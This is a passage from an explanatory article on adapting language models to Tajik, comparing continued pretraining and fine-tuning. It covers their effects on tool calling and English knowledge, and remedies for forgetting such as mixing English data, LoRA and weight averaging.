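Fine-tuning took 2.1 hours on three chips, compared with 47 hours for continued pretraining. It restored the English score and doubled the Tajik one, even measured against the lenient starting score. The model may have recovered so quickly because much of its tool-calling skill had survived, or because the fine-tuning data contained about 132,000 tool-calling conversations, enough to teach the skill from scratch.

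The model did not regain one part of the skill, which was making no call when no available tool was suitable. On 29 further requests of this kind, it got 18 right in English before training and 9 after fine-tuning. In Tajik, the number fell from 9 to 2, using the lenient scoring for the original model. A second pass over the same fine-tuning data barely helped. Saidzoda and colleagues think their data caused this, because they had kept only tool-calling conversations with at least one call, so the model never saw an example of declining. They have not yet tested this by putting the missing conversations back.

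### What happened to general knowledge

The researchers also gave the model multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU has English exam questions in 57 subjects, and the Tajik knowledge test covers subjects such as history, literature and law.

| Stage | English knowledge (MMLU) | Tajik knowledge | Tajik reading (Belebele) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.8% | 28.0% | 37.6% |
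| After continued pretraining | 49.5% | 33.0% | 36.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 52.5% | 35.0% | 40.0% |

Continued pretraining lowered the model's English knowledge score by 11.3 points, and fine-tuning restored only 3.0 of them. The English fine-tuning data consisted entirely of tool-calling conversations, which may be why tool calling recovered fully and general knowledge did not. The model's Tajik knowledge score rose 7 points overall but was still only 10 points above guessing. The changes in Tajik reading were too small to distinguish from chance.

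Some of the loss on MMLU could also be due to the test's format. The researchers took the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's choice, and a model can get worse at choosing letters without forgetting the subject. They had no lenient version of this test.

The study followed a single training run. Between 3.6% and 5.8% of the training documents were mostly gibberish because the researchers had decoded them with the wrong tokenizer. They didn't measure whether this added to the damage. The same translation system produced both the Tajik fine-tuning conversations and the Tajik test, which may have raised the final Tajik score.

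Nobody fine-tuned the original model without continued pretraining, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. Fine-tuning alone might have reached 64% in Tajik tool calling and kept more of the model's English. The 5-point rise in Tajik knowledge after continued pretraining is the only direct evidence that the model learned anything useful from the plain text.

### Does plain text harm a model that already knows the language?

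Saidzoda and colleagues say they used continued pretraining because the model's Tajik was poor. They add that, in their other work, continued pretraining before fine-tuning could do more harm than good when the model already handled Tajik. They cite no source for this claim, and the closest published results from the same lab give it little support.

*Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B* (Saidzoda, Abdusalomzoda and colleagues, 2026), a report on the lab's earlier models, contains the most relevant results. Qwen3 8B already answered 57.9% of the Tajik reading questions correctly. Continued pretraining with LoRA on about 375 million tokens of Tajik, repeated four times, raised this to 67.8%, while the model's English MMLU score fell by 0.3 points. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the remark.

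A smaller experiment in the same report fits the remark better. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on Tajik news and books, at most 21 million tokens per pass, using LoRA only in the attention layers. The model got better at predicting Tajik text, but its reading score fell from 48.6% to 44.9%. The same light training left the reading scores of the 1.7B and 8B models roughly unchanged.

The lab evidently skips continued pretraining for some strong models and only fine-tunes them. *Gemma-4-31B Tajik SFT e1 (LoRA adapter)*, published by Tohirju, the account behind the tool-calling model, reports that training a 31B model on 1.1 million Tajik examples raised its Tajik knowledge score from 58.3% to 60.0% and lowered its reading score from 84.6% to 83.8%. Saidzoda Lab's *Qwen3.6-27B — Tajik*, the card for what the lab calls its most capable Tajik model, also lists only fine-tuning. Neither card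 compares its model with a version that had continued pretraining.

Training a model further in one language does not always lower its English scores much. In *Soro* (2026), Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues describe two Tajik assistants built on the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. They chose Gemma 3 partly because it was already the best at Tajik among the models they tested. They used LoRA for continued pretraining on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik, then fine-tuned on 40,000 examples that another model had written from Tajik textbooks and similar sources. The average score on six Tajik tests rose from 50.4% for Google's instruction-tuned 12B model to 56.4%, and from 55.8% to 62.3% at 27B. They report that English MMLU scores did not fall substantially.

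Several differences could explain why Soro kept its English and the tool-calling model did not. Soro's models were 5 to 10 times as large and were trained on their Tajik text for about one pass instead of three. Their text also included English educational material translated into Tajik, which may have kept general knowledge in use. The projects differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered.

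### Fine-tuning causes forgetting too

Fine-tuning a model in new languages can cause forgetting similar to that caused by continued pretraining, which has the worse reputation for it. In *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models*, Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues (2024) took models that could already follow English instructions and trained all their weights on MultiAlpaca, a set of requests and answers in 11 languages other than English.

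Some of the models were the instruction-tuned versions that Mistral and Meta had released. The researchers had made the others themselves by fine-tuning base models on Alpaca, an English set built from the same seed requests as MultiAlpaca. These are averages over five English tests and four multilingual ones, out of 100:

| Model | Earlier English instruction training | English, before and after | Other languages, before and after |
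|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral's own | 44.9 → 33.2 | 26.2 → 30.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 34.3 → 37.1 | 23.8 → 33.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta's own | 37.2 → 17.8 | 40.5 → 30.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 24.7 → 26.5 | 39.7 → 42.7 |

The companies' models lost much of their English ability, and Llama also got worse in the other languages. Llama's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 73.5 to 18.2. The models that started with Alpaca improved in both English and the other languages.

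Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on how similar the two sets of instructions are. When they are alike, the second round of training requires little change in how the model responds in English. Mistral's internal activations on English prompts shifted three to four times as much after mismatched training as after matched training. A second pair of matching datasets gave the same pattern.

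But the companies' models had also been through much more elaborate instruction training, so they had more to lose. That can't fully explain the difference, because the Alpaca models not only lost less but also ended up better in English. Still, the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from a mismatch between the datasets and how much came from replacing good training data with worse.

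The Qwen3 experiments allow a comparison of the two methods on the same English test. The lab fine-tuned the 0.6B base model on over a million Tajik examples before giving it plain text, and gave the 8B model plain text first. The table shows changes from each starting model, in percentage points:

| Model and training so far | Tajik reading | English MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, fine-tuning for 3 passes | +1.4 | −6.2 |
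| 0.6B, fine-tuning for 8 passes | −1.1 | −8.2 |
| 0.6B, then 2 passes over Tajik text | +2.1 | −8.5 |
| 8B, 4 passes over Tajik text | +9.9 | −0.3 |
| 8B, then fine-tuning for 3 passes | +11.4 | −1.2 |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all the decline in the 0.6B model's abilities, and the training on plain text that followed caused almost none. Small models often favor one answer letter, which can distort their scores. But a new preference for one letter doesn't explain the decline, because the model's most frequent letter made up about the same share of its MMLU answers before and after fine-tuning.

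The order of training could explain part of the contrast, since the method applied first has more existing abilities to damage. The 8B model lost little under either method. It started with more general knowledge and may have had more capacity to learn Tajik, but the two runs also differed in LoRA settings and starting model, so they are only weak evidence about the effect of size.

### What each remedy restores

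The most direct remedy is to include data in the original language. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this and several alternatives on the companies' instruction-tuned models. Each cell gives the English average and then the average in other languages:

| Training on MultiAlpaca | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 44.9 / 26.2 | 37.2 / 40.5 |
| No remedy | 33.2 / 30.2 | 17.8 / 30.2 |
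| 10% English examples, original answers | 40.4 / 27.6 | 34.5 / 35.9 |
| 5% English examples, answers by the model itself | 39.4 / 29.8 | 23.6 / 34.8 |
| 10% English examples, answers by the model itself | 39.4 / 27.4 | 17.3 / 20.4 |
| Freezing the layers that earlier tuning changed most | 29.4 / 26.3 | 30.6 / 32.0 |
| LoRA | 34.1 / 32.1 | 14.2 / 7.5 |

Adding 10% English examples recovered 62% of Mistral's lost English score and 86% of Llama's. When companies don't publish their instruction data, developers can have the model answer English requests before training it on the new language, then use those answers as the English examples. This worked well for Mistral. For Llama, adding 5% of these answers helped, but adding 10% gave worse results than adding none, so single runs in this experiment are unreliable.

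Recovery varied by benchmark, which the averages don't show. When 10% English examples were added, Mistral's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 46.2 to 59.3, higher than before the multilingual training. But its score on AlpacaEval, where another model judges open-ended answers, had already fallen from 35 to 15, and it fell further to 8 with the English examples.

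Llama's MMLU scores also suggest that apparent forgetting can be a problem of answer format. Llama scored 34.0 before the multilingual training, 23.9 after it, and 60.3 when the training data included English examples. A small share of ordinary English instructions can't have taught it enough about the exam subjects to raise its score by 36 points. The knowledge must already have been in the model, but its answers weren't in a form the test accepted. Some reported losses and recoveries of knowledge may therefore be changes in how a model answers.

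An instruction-tuned model starts with more abilities to preserve, but starting from one isn't enough to preserve them. It worked well in the Basque experiments, but most of those models trained on instruction data alongside the Basque text. The companies' models that Aggarwal and colleagues used were also instruction-tuned, and they lost the most.

LoRA has not reliably protected a model's old abilities. It did little to preserve Mistral's English, and the Llama run looks like a failure because its scores collapsed in every language. The Tajik tool-calling model lost 11.3 points on MMLU even though it was trained only with LoRA. After light LoRA training on Tajik news and books, Qwen3's MMLU score fell by 9.4 points at 0.6B, 3.3 at 1.7B and 0.4 at 4B, and rose by 0.5 at 8B. The 0.6B figure is doubtful because the model's preferred answer letter also changed, and the lab did not record what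 text the smallest and largest models were trained on. LoRA also limits how much a model learns, so the model may learn less of the new language and still lose old abilities.

Weight averaging, a simple form of the merging described earlier, works after training is over. Liashkov and colleagues combined each Soro model with Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 of the same size:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = 0.8\,\theta_{\text{Soro}} + 0.2\,\theta_{\text{Gemma}}$$

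The final model keeps most of what the Tajik training changed but moves a fifth of the way back toward Google's model.

A rough calculation shows why a small step back can help. Suppose that the loss on English grows with the square of the distance from the original weights, and that the loss on Tajik grows with the square of the distance from the Tajik-trained ones. If $\lambda$ is the share of the change that the developer keeps, then

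$$\text{English damage} \propto \lambda^2, \qquad \text{Tajik gain lost} \propto (1-\lambda)^2$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.8, the English damage falls to 64% of its full size, and the model keeps 96% of the Tajik gain. Real loss surfaces are less regular, but a small step back toward the original weights loses little of the Tajik gain whenever the Tajik-trained weights sit near the bottom of a smooth valley.

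Averaging turned out even better than this for Soro, because the Tajik scores rose as well:

| Model size | Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | Soro before averaging | Soro after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B | 50.4% | 56.4% | 58.2% |
| 27B | 55.8% | 62.3% | 63.8% |

Liashkov and colleagues also report that averaging closed most of the remaining gap in English, and they suggest that the two models' knowledge was largely complementary. Google's instruction tuning was far more extensive than 40,000 examples, and any general knowledge it helped the model use would also help on the Tajik tests, one of which is a translation of MMLU. Selection may explain part of the rise in Tajik scores, since the researchers tried shares of Gemma from 5% to 90% and chose the one that scored best on the same tests.

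Averaging doesn't require examples of the lost ability, as fine-tuning on English data does, because the original weights supply it. It could therefore in principle restore skills that the developer never thought to test. The Soro results don't show this for tool calling or other skills that depend on an exact format, and a one-fifth share for the original weights might be too small to bring back a format that the new training has erased. Trying another ratio requires no training, so a developer who wants such a skill back can test for it at different ratios and choose accordingly.
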